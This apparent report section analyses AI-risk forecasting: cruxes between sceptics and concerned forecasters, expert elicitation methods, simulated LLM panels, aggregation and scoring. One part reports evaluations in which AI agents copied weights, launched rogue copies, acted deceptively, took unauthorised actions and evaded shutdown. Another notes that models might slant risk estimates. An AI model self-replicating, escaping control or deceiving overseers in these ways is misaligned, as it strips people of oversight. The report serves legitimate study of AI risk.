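Yael gave a "yes" a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, which makes g about 22%. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, roughly 5% less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues take 5.35% of the gap to get 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives about one point. By either calculation, the best shared crux in the project would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

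The 5% also depends on whose forecast is right. If a "yes" has a 31.5% chance, as Yael thinks, the expected reduction in disagreement is zero, because Yael's estimate would not change on average. If it has a 15% chance, as Blake thinks, the expected reduction is almost 10%. The pair expect to converge only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does, and a "no" would reassure Yael. A "yes" would widen their disagreement, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would.

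Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that narrows the gap by less than one percentage point but by much more on the logarithmic scale. The sceptics expected to learn little from the question because they gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' value of information using the concerned group's probabilities, it was about 120 times as high.

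### The resolution terms

The question is whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a project with similar objectives will conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The detailed rules define each ability.

| Ability | Definition in the rules |
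|---|---|
| Replication | Models can "create detailed and executable plans for duplicating themselves without direct human intervention" |
| Acquiring resources | Models can "independently gather or obtain" the physical, digital or other resources they need to run and replicate |
| Avoiding shutdown | Models can "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" when "operating outside a controlled environment" |

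Evaluators must show the abilities "in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate real-world conditions", and each project sets its own standard for what counts as effective. If projects disagree, a panel of experts tries to determine what most of them believe.

These requirements differ greatly in difficulty. A model needs only a workable plan to meet the replication condition, but it has to actually resist being turned off to meet the shutdown condition. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong found the terms confusing and thought one interpretation was much harder to satisfy than the others. The reader expected that satisfying it would take a team of human engineers, because the largest models run on specialised hardware.

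### What evaluators had found by late 2026

RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from UK AISI, provided an early baseline. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) out of a company's systems, installing them on other computers and staying there for a long time. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

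In May 2026 Palisade Research reported that AI agents had broken into remote computers, copied model weights onto them and launched working copies, which then attacked other computers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and those using GPT-5.4 in 33%. This goes beyond the replication condition, which requires only a plan. However, the tests relied on four chosen types of security flaw, so they are weaker evidence about well-defended computers.

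METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those months could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security measures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

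This finding is not enough for a "yes". A rogue deployment that a company could easily find and shut down would not satisfy the condition on avoiding shutdown, and the rules require a firmer conclusion than "plausibly". But METR's report makes the median sceptic's 1% look much too low, with four years left before the deadline.

Incidents later in the year added evidence on individual abilities. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how deceptive an agent was and how far it knowingly overreached, including by using resources it was not meant to have. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. At the end of September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about an incident involving OpenAI and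 Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

Even a serious incident does not resolve the question by itself. An evaluator has to conclude that the most advanced models have all three abilities, and an agent that escapes from a test environment may be unable to survive once people try to stop it.

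People also disagree about how to describe these events. The Senate subcommittee called its hearing "Rogue AI". A few weeks earlier, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major cases of agents escaping containment but called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. As with the blackmail experiments of 2025, both descriptions fit the same record of what the agents did.

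### Whether both camps would accept an answer

A "yes" could satisfy the rules without changing a sceptic's view of the risk much. In 2023, a sceptic called James listed several reasons. Models might barely have the abilities, or might never use them outside a test. They might do no harm and be unable to improve themselves, and the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. James could therefore accept that METR was right and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

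Some concerned participants would have found a "yes" reassuring, because evaluators would have caught the abilities in time. Others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer than they had believed, and a few expected these effects to cancel out. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people also pictured different events when they answered. Someone who expects dangerous AI may have imagined a model defying a government, while a skeptic may have imagined a "yes" on a technicality.

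The rules for judging the result could also cause disputes. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group that the organisers choose, decide which projects are similar enough to METR to count. Open Philanthropy funded the study and helped to recruit the concerned group, so a sceptic who disliked the result could reasonably object. The organisers wrote a better rule for a different question about AI regulation in the United States. If the answer is unclear, a panel of forecasters decides, and each camp recommends half of the panel.

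Another concern is METR's dependence on the companies it assesses. In its spring assessment, companies could withdraw without public notice and redact their confidential information, but they could not veto the report. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was hard to defend and not very relevant to its main findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had stricter terms. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

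These pressures are more likely to hide a dangerous ability than to invent one, so they make a "yes" more credible and a "no" less so. This is a problem for the crux, because Rosenberg and colleagues expected most of the convergence to come from a "no" reassuring concerned participants. A sceptic might still distrust a "yes" because METR exists to look for catastrophic risks.

Better terms could remove some of these problems. Both groups could agree in advance how long a copied model must keep running while a competent team tries to shut it down, and could choose the team together. They could also record how much each level of success would change their estimates. These terms would give a definite answer to James's complaint about abilities that barely exist. The complaint that nothing in the test requires harm would remain, because no one could safely run a test that required it.

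### Common ground between rival accounts

Other opponents have simply written down what they agree on. Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would change the world gradually, much as electricity and the internet did. That November, writers from both sides published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

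The collaborators agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making advanced AI reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They wanted more transparency and auditing, and governments that can track what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that it would be bad if a company secretly used AI to improve AI at a runaway pace.

The essay only clarified the two sides' positions on the main dispute. Both accepted that AI would be a normal technology until companies built a very strong form of general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed about when, if ever, companies would do this. The result was similar in the 2023 project, where both groups expected powerful AI but their estimates of when human control would end differed by four centuries.

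The agreement on policy is more useful because it does not depend on that date. Outside auditing would help people who expect superintelligence soon to notice it coming, and give people who expect slow change better evidence for their view.

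## Structured expert elicitation on AI risk

A government may have to decide whether to restrict a model before anyone can test how dangerous it is. Expert elicitation provides estimates in the meantime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical estimates are easier to correct. If experts predict a tenfold rise in losses from cyberattacks and losses stay flat, reviewers can see that the prediction failed and look for the reason. A prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute.

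### Three procedures

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and arguments without names, and the experts revise their answers, usually more than once. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but it also prevents experts from asking each other what they meant.

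The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. They first research the question and answer it alone, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to check whether they understand the question in the same way and know the same facts. Finally, each expert gives a second estimate in private. The experts don't have to agree, because the organisers combine these estimates, often by averaging them.

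Delphi and IDEA normally count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's 1991 method gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty accurately. Each expert first answers calibration questions whose answers the organisers know but the expert does not, giving a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. For a well-calibrated expert, over many questions, the true answer should fall below the range 5% of the time, between the bottom of the range and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the top of the range 45% of the time, and above the range 5% of the time.

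The calibration score measures how far an expert's record departs from these shares. For N questions, let s be the observed share in each of the four regions and p the expected share. The organisers calculate

2N × the sum over the four regions of s × ln(s / p)

and use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score. An information score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well by answering "between zero and a billion" every time. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organisers can drop anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off.

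Suppose three experts answer ten calibration questions and then estimate what share of novices could finish a laboratory task with help from the newest chatbots. The information scores are invented, and among the true answers that fall inside each expert's ranges, as many are above the expert's median estimates as below them.

| Expert | True answers below / inside / above the range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight | Estimate |
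|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 8 / 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 80% | 10% |
| B | 2 / 6 / 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 20% | 40% |
| C | 3 / 4 / 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.4% | 50% |

The panel's estimate is 33% with equal weights, because two of the three experts expect a high figure. It falls to 16% with Cooke's weights, which give Expert C almost no influence because C's ranges missed the true value six times in ten, when they should have missed about once.

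Ten questions is a small sample, however. If one more true answer had fallen below Expert A's ranges and one more above them, A's calibration score would have dropped to 0.10 and the panel's estimate would have risen to 30%. The choice of weights matters little when well-calibrated and badly calibrated experts give similar answers. In a 2019 study of ice sheets and sea levels that Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, the two kinds of weights produced similar medians for 2050 under strong warming.

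### From benchmark scores to ransomware losses

Elicitation can help with the third step of claims like the pathogen claim, which goes from a skill to its effect in the world. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model estimates yearly losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

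The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, mostly from historical data. They then took tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks and asked what each factor's value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, but nothing harder. Human experts answered these questions for only one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized firms. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The elicitation followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. Ten factors with five tasks each made a full set of 50 estimates per expert in each round, though the researchers skipped factors that were already close to certain.

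The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on numbers of attackers, attempts or dollars. Their estimates of those quantities also diverged more as the benchmark task got harder. The difference may arise partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. It may also reflect real uncertainty about what criminals would do with a much more capable AI.

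These differences compound. If one expert's figure for each of the four factors is twice another's, their estimates of yearly losses differ by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues kept such differences visible by running thousands of simulations and drawing all the factors in each run from a single expert. The resulting spread of possible losses includes the disagreement between experts.

A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor at only a third of its value without AI, apparently without taking that value into account. Another gave the same answer for all five benchmark tasks, which may have been a slip or a considered view that success on the benchmark has no bearing on the factor being estimated. Some experts also seemed unaware of how unusual their answers were. Experts who are far from the rest of the group would normally have reason to give wider ranges, but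 the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert.

The benchmarks are also a weak point. Neither tests an AI's ability to trick people into giving up passwords, so experts had to infer that ability from success at technical puzzles. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The models are more useful for finding out where people disagree. If two experts' loss estimates differ tenfold, they can check whether they disagree about how many criminals would join in or how often attacks would work, then look for evidence on that factor.

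### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds. The study covered 24 types of risk, and experts rated only those they knew about, so each type had between 34 and 163 raters. After each round, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and the anonymized reasons people had given.

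For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for some of the risks.

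| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With new safeguards, five still had more than a 10% chance, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

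These figures are high partly because the definition of a catastrophe was broad. It included a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, and severe harm to democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that two experts who both answered 20% may have had quite different events in mind. The figures are therefore not comparable with the forecasts of extinction or lasting collapse in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

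The experts also rated how vulnerable each of seven groups was to each risk and how much responsibility the group had for addressing that risk. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched the median exactly. Experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". They mostly agreed that users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments had the most responsibility.

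Saeri and colleagues think the remaining disagreements about vulnerability are largely empirical, because better data could show who is exposed to what. They consider the disagreements about responsibility largely normative. Their example is whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for harm caused by many AI agents interacting. The answer depends on how much blame to assign to a distant cause, which more data would not settle.

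This distinction is useful, but the ratings of responsibility combine facts and values. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for one number. A low rating for a computing company may reflect a moral judgement that it should not have to prevent the harm, or a belief that it could not, which engineers could check. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these questions. Asking them separately would show how much of the disagreement is about values. Saeri and colleagues suggest trying adversarial collaboration for disagreements that remain after a Delphi study.

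### When a model matched the virologists

Other experts have estimated how an AI model's result on a particular test would change the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

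Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after they answered, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it.

Before o3's result, someone who gave both median figures, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the model matched the team, could have given the model at most a 20% chance of matching it, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once o3 had matched the team, that person should have put the risk at 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel about the Active Site trial, in August 2025 or later, the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The later question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so its wording doesn't explain the low estimate.

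The two panels had different members, which may explain the difference. People may also have taken the test less seriously once a model had passed it. Or the original participants may have imagined that a model that matched the virologists would be much more capable in other ways than o3 turned out to be. Asking them again would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, a forecast of the form "if a model passes this test, the risk will be five times as high" is weak evidence of what the same experts will think after a model passes.

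The experts also estimated how safeguards would change the risk, which is relevant to the decision step. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Someone who doubts the 1.25% could still accept that these safeguards would remove most of any extra risk.

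### Forecasts of developers' speed

One set of expert estimates about AI can already be checked against a measured result, unlike a forecast of an epidemic in 2028. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR in which 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer and the rest up to $100.

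| Source | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The machine-learning experts expected a task that takes an hour without AI to take about 37 minutes with it, but it took about 71. The two groups of outside experts made almost identical forecasts, and both wrongly expected AI to speed up the work. After weeks of work, the programmers still thought AI had made them faster.

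The experts answered a survey once, without going through a Delphi or IDEA process, so the trial doesn't show how well those procedures work. Discussion might have helped if someone had pointed out that AI tools struggle with very large projects, or that people who know a project well have less to gain from them. But the two groups' averages were so close that comparing them would not have revealed a problem.

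Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to other programmers or later tools, and the follow-up suggests they were right. In a new experiment with 57 programmers, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that AI cut the time per task by 18% for people from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Both results are consistent with no effect, but both probably underestimate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

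In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. The experts' forecasts were badly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but they may be about right, or too low, for those of 2026.

### Language models as panel members

Human panels are too slow and expensive to fill in thousands of numbers. For eight of their nine cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to check for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts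 and the damage were all 70% too low, the estimated losses would be too low by a factor of 37.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the scores of other agents. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of about five percentage points, whereas averaging the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels' accuracy fell sharply, so their estimates evidently relied on real knowledge about the agents. However, predicting one benchmark score from others is much easier than predicting harm.

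They also used GPT-5.1 to repeat an earlier study in which two panels of human experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, but the two panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1's agreement with one panel is therefore little evidence that its estimates are right.

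The simulated panels estimated that a successful ransomware attack would bring in less money than the baseline without AI. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. Most of the simulated experts had mistakenly multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was about the $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The human expert who went below a baseline in the original study was also low by a factor of about three and may have made the same mistake, although that answer could have been about a different quantity.

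Testing questions on language models takes little effort and can reveal ambiguous wording before experts spend weeks on them. Counting the models as extra votes is harder to justify, because five personas played by one model are closer to one expert than to five. In the first round, two personas played by the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panels saw feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4.

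The simulated experts' stated uncertainty is also unreliable. In the benchmark test, the ranges they called plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. This affected Murray and colleagues' results for state espionage, where AI seemed to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that current tools would hinder such skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the largest possible losses and so lowered the average.

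Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. They worry about circularity, since an AI model would be helping to estimate the danger of systems much like itself, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and slant its answers. They also expect policymakers to trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if the two are equally accurate. Newer models may make better estimates than those in these studies, but both concerns would remain. People who already distrust AI companies would have good reason to reject a safety finding that depended on those companies' products.

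### Choosing experts and asking questions

An organiser can influence the result of any panel by choosing who sits on it. Saeri and colleagues required participants to have two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Others put themselves forward. People who choose to work on AI risk probably worry about it more than other AI experts do, and participants were asked about the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that generalists would not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart.

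Knowing the subject does not guarantee a good estimate. Before the Active Site trial ended, the median virologist expected 40% of novices with chatbots to finish the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. About 5% finished them. The groups were small enough that the difference between their forecasts could be due to chance, but the result does not support deferring to virologists. Jackson and colleagues point out that few people know both a field such as virology and how AI systems work, and that good estimates need both.

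When two camps disagree, it would help to let each nominate half the panel and to publish each half's estimates alongside the combined ones. Neither camp could then blame the result on the other's choice of experts, though the panel would not necessarily be more accurate.

The questions can also influence the answers, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just seen. This tendency, called anchoring, is a reason to doubt estimates that start from a baseline, as Murray and colleagues' do. But without a baseline, experts who disagree about how common ransomware was before AI will give different estimates of how common it is with AI, even if they agree about what AI adds. Saeri and colleagues described their "pragmatic safeguards" without figures, partly to avoid anchoring, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

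Organisers could measure the baseline's effect by giving two random halves of a panel different but defensible baselines. If the final estimates differed by nearly as much as the baselines, the panel would have added little judgement of its own. Giving experts a blank form in later rounds would also help. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

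### Calibration without catastrophes

Cooke's method needs questions with known answers, and no one has a record of forecasting actual AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a model of catastrophic risk without observing the outcomes it is meant to prevent. Organisers can instead use smaller questions, such as when an AI model will reach a certain score or how a trial will turn out.

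The Forecasting Research Institute similarly ranked its 77 respondents on the Active Site trial by their accuracy on 12 questions whose answers were known by the end. The 15 most accurate gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. That difference is small relative to the disagreement among respondents, since the middle half of all estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

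The choice of calibration questions could change the result much more. Models matched the virologists years earlier than experts expected, but chatbots helped novices in the laboratory less than experts expected. Questions about benchmark scores would therefore favour people who expect rapid progress, while questions about laboratory trials would favour people who doubt that high scores have much real-world effect. A fair set would include both kinds, and the camps would need to agree on the mix before anyone knew the answers.

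People who answer related questions well may still be wrong about the disputed one. The programmers in METR's trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. Calibration questions about task length could have made them look like reliable judges of their own work, but they were wrong about whether AI was speeding it up. The gap between predicting the results of a trial with novices and predicting a deliberately caused epidemic is far larger. Calibration questions can identify people who are overconfident about ordinary events, which is a good reason to give those people's forecasts less weight, but they can't show that the remaining forecasters are right about an unprecedented event.

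### Convergence and social pressure

Estimates often move closer together between rounds, partly because people dislike standing out or assume that the others know something. Anonymity removes the fear of contradicting a particular colleague, but everyone can still see where the majority is. Organisers may therefore be wrong to take convergence as a sign that the panel is approaching the truth.

All five personas in the simulated panels had the same briefing, so they could not have learned new evidence from one another. Feedback still cut the difference between them by about four fifths, perhaps because they found each other's arguments persuasive. A group of people can also converge without new evidence, and the narrower range makes the panel look more certain than its evidence justifies.

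Defenders of Delphi and IDEA can reply that some disagreement should disappear. An expert who misread a baseline, for example, should change the estimate after learning what the question meant. Organisers can distinguish such corrections from conformity by asking experts who change their estimates which fact or argument persuaded them. They can also publish the first-round estimates alongside the final ones. Lorenz and Fritz found that, in simulated panels, the first-round spread indicated uncertainty better than the final spread. If a human panel's range shrinks by half and nobody can give a reason, readers should rely on the wider first-round range.

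## Combining forecasts and checking them against outcomes

Many panels combine their members' estimates into a single figure, such as a 2% chance of a disaster by 2030, and someone has to choose the formula for doing so. The choice hardly matters when members roughly agree, but it can determine the figure when one camp puts a risk at 0.1% and another at 25%. If the forecast has a deadline, anyone can later score it against what happened.

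### The Brier score

Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier score, the square of its distance from the outcome. The outcome, o, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. A forecaster's record is their average score over many questions.

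The Brier score rewards honesty. If a person believes the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q.

Brier scores are a poor guide to who is right about rare events because the expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. If the true probability is 1%, a person who reports 0.1% can expect a score only 0.00008 worse than someone who reports 1%. A logarithmic score, like the one used to calculate the value of information in the 2023 project on AI risk, penalises this error more heavily, but it can't make up for a lack of events. Suppose that a set of independent risks all have the same probability, either 0.1% or 1%. If none of them happens, it takes about 77 to halve the odds that the probability is 1% rather than 0.1%.

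### Combining estimates that are far apart

Suppose three people put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 25%.

| Formula | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 8.7% |
| Average of log odds | 1.5% |
| Median | 1.0% |

To average log odds, an organiser turns each probability into odds, averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the average back into a probability. For forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 25%, the odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 3, and the average is about 1 to 67, or 1.5%.

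The mean is the right answer for a reader who thinks each of the three people is equally likely to have the correct probability. Nearly all of the mean comes from the 25% estimate. The average of log odds gives tenfold disagreements about the same weight whether the risks are small or larger, so a very confident sceptic has a lot of influence. In the 2023 project, one sceptic's final estimate was 0.0001%. If the lowest of the three estimates fell from 0.1% to that figure, the mean would still be 8.7% and the median 1%, but the average of log odds would drop to 0.15%.

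A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but when a panel splits into two distant camps, the median depends on which camp has more members. The next table shows a panel of 11 in which every sceptic says 0.1% and every concerned member says 25%.

| Panel | Mean | Average of log odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sceptics, 5 concerned | 11.4% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 sceptics, 6 concerned | 13.7% | 2.3% | 25% |

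Replacing one sceptic with one concerned member raises the median 250-fold, although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

Some organisers also push the combined figure away from 50% by multiplying the average log odds by a number greater than 1. Forecasters call this extremising. If three people each say 70% based on different evidence, the group knows more than any one of them and should be more confident. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 raises the figure to 78%. If all three have read the same report, the group should stay at 70%.

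For a small risk, the same push away from 50% turns 1.5% into 0.18%. This makes sense only if 50% was a reasonable estimate before anyone looked at the evidence. If everyone had started from 0.1%, perhaps because similar disasters have been rare, a group estimate of 1.5% would reflect evidence that the risk is higher than usual. An equally strong push away from 0.1% would raise the estimate to about 5.5%. The two results differ thirtyfold, and each camp could defend the one it preferred. For a risk like this, separate figures for each camp are more informative than any combined figure.

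### The 2022 tournament

Combining estimates would be easier if the camps could first persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they could in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, with deadlines ranging from a couple of years away to the end of the century.

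Participants first made forecasts alone. They revised them after discussing the questions in teams, at first with people from their own group and later with people from the other group. They wrote out their reasons and predicted what other participants would say. The organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted the others' forecasts accurately.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes combined. It defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

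| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and the bonuses for persuasion made little visible difference.

Several participants offered explanations in the discussion below the announcement. The teams argued in written comment threads, and one person recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details by then. Others mentioned hastily written notes, teammates they knew by little more than an anonymous username, and team loyalties that may have made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

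These problems probably made agreement somewhat harder, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of it. Opponents in the 2023 project spoke regularly by video and hardly converged either.

The tournament's experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a serious threat. The gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect who signed up.

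The format used for small probabilities can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could explain a good part of the gap between two camps.

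### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many academic subjects (MMLU) and understanding of long passages (QuALITY). The last row is for AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

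| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% each time would have scored better, at 0.25. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so each group's four errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

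Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

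Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result suggests that a panel on AI evaluations should publish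 a plain extrapolation next to its own forecast, so that readers can see whether the panel's judgement adds anything.

### Why a better record does not pick a side

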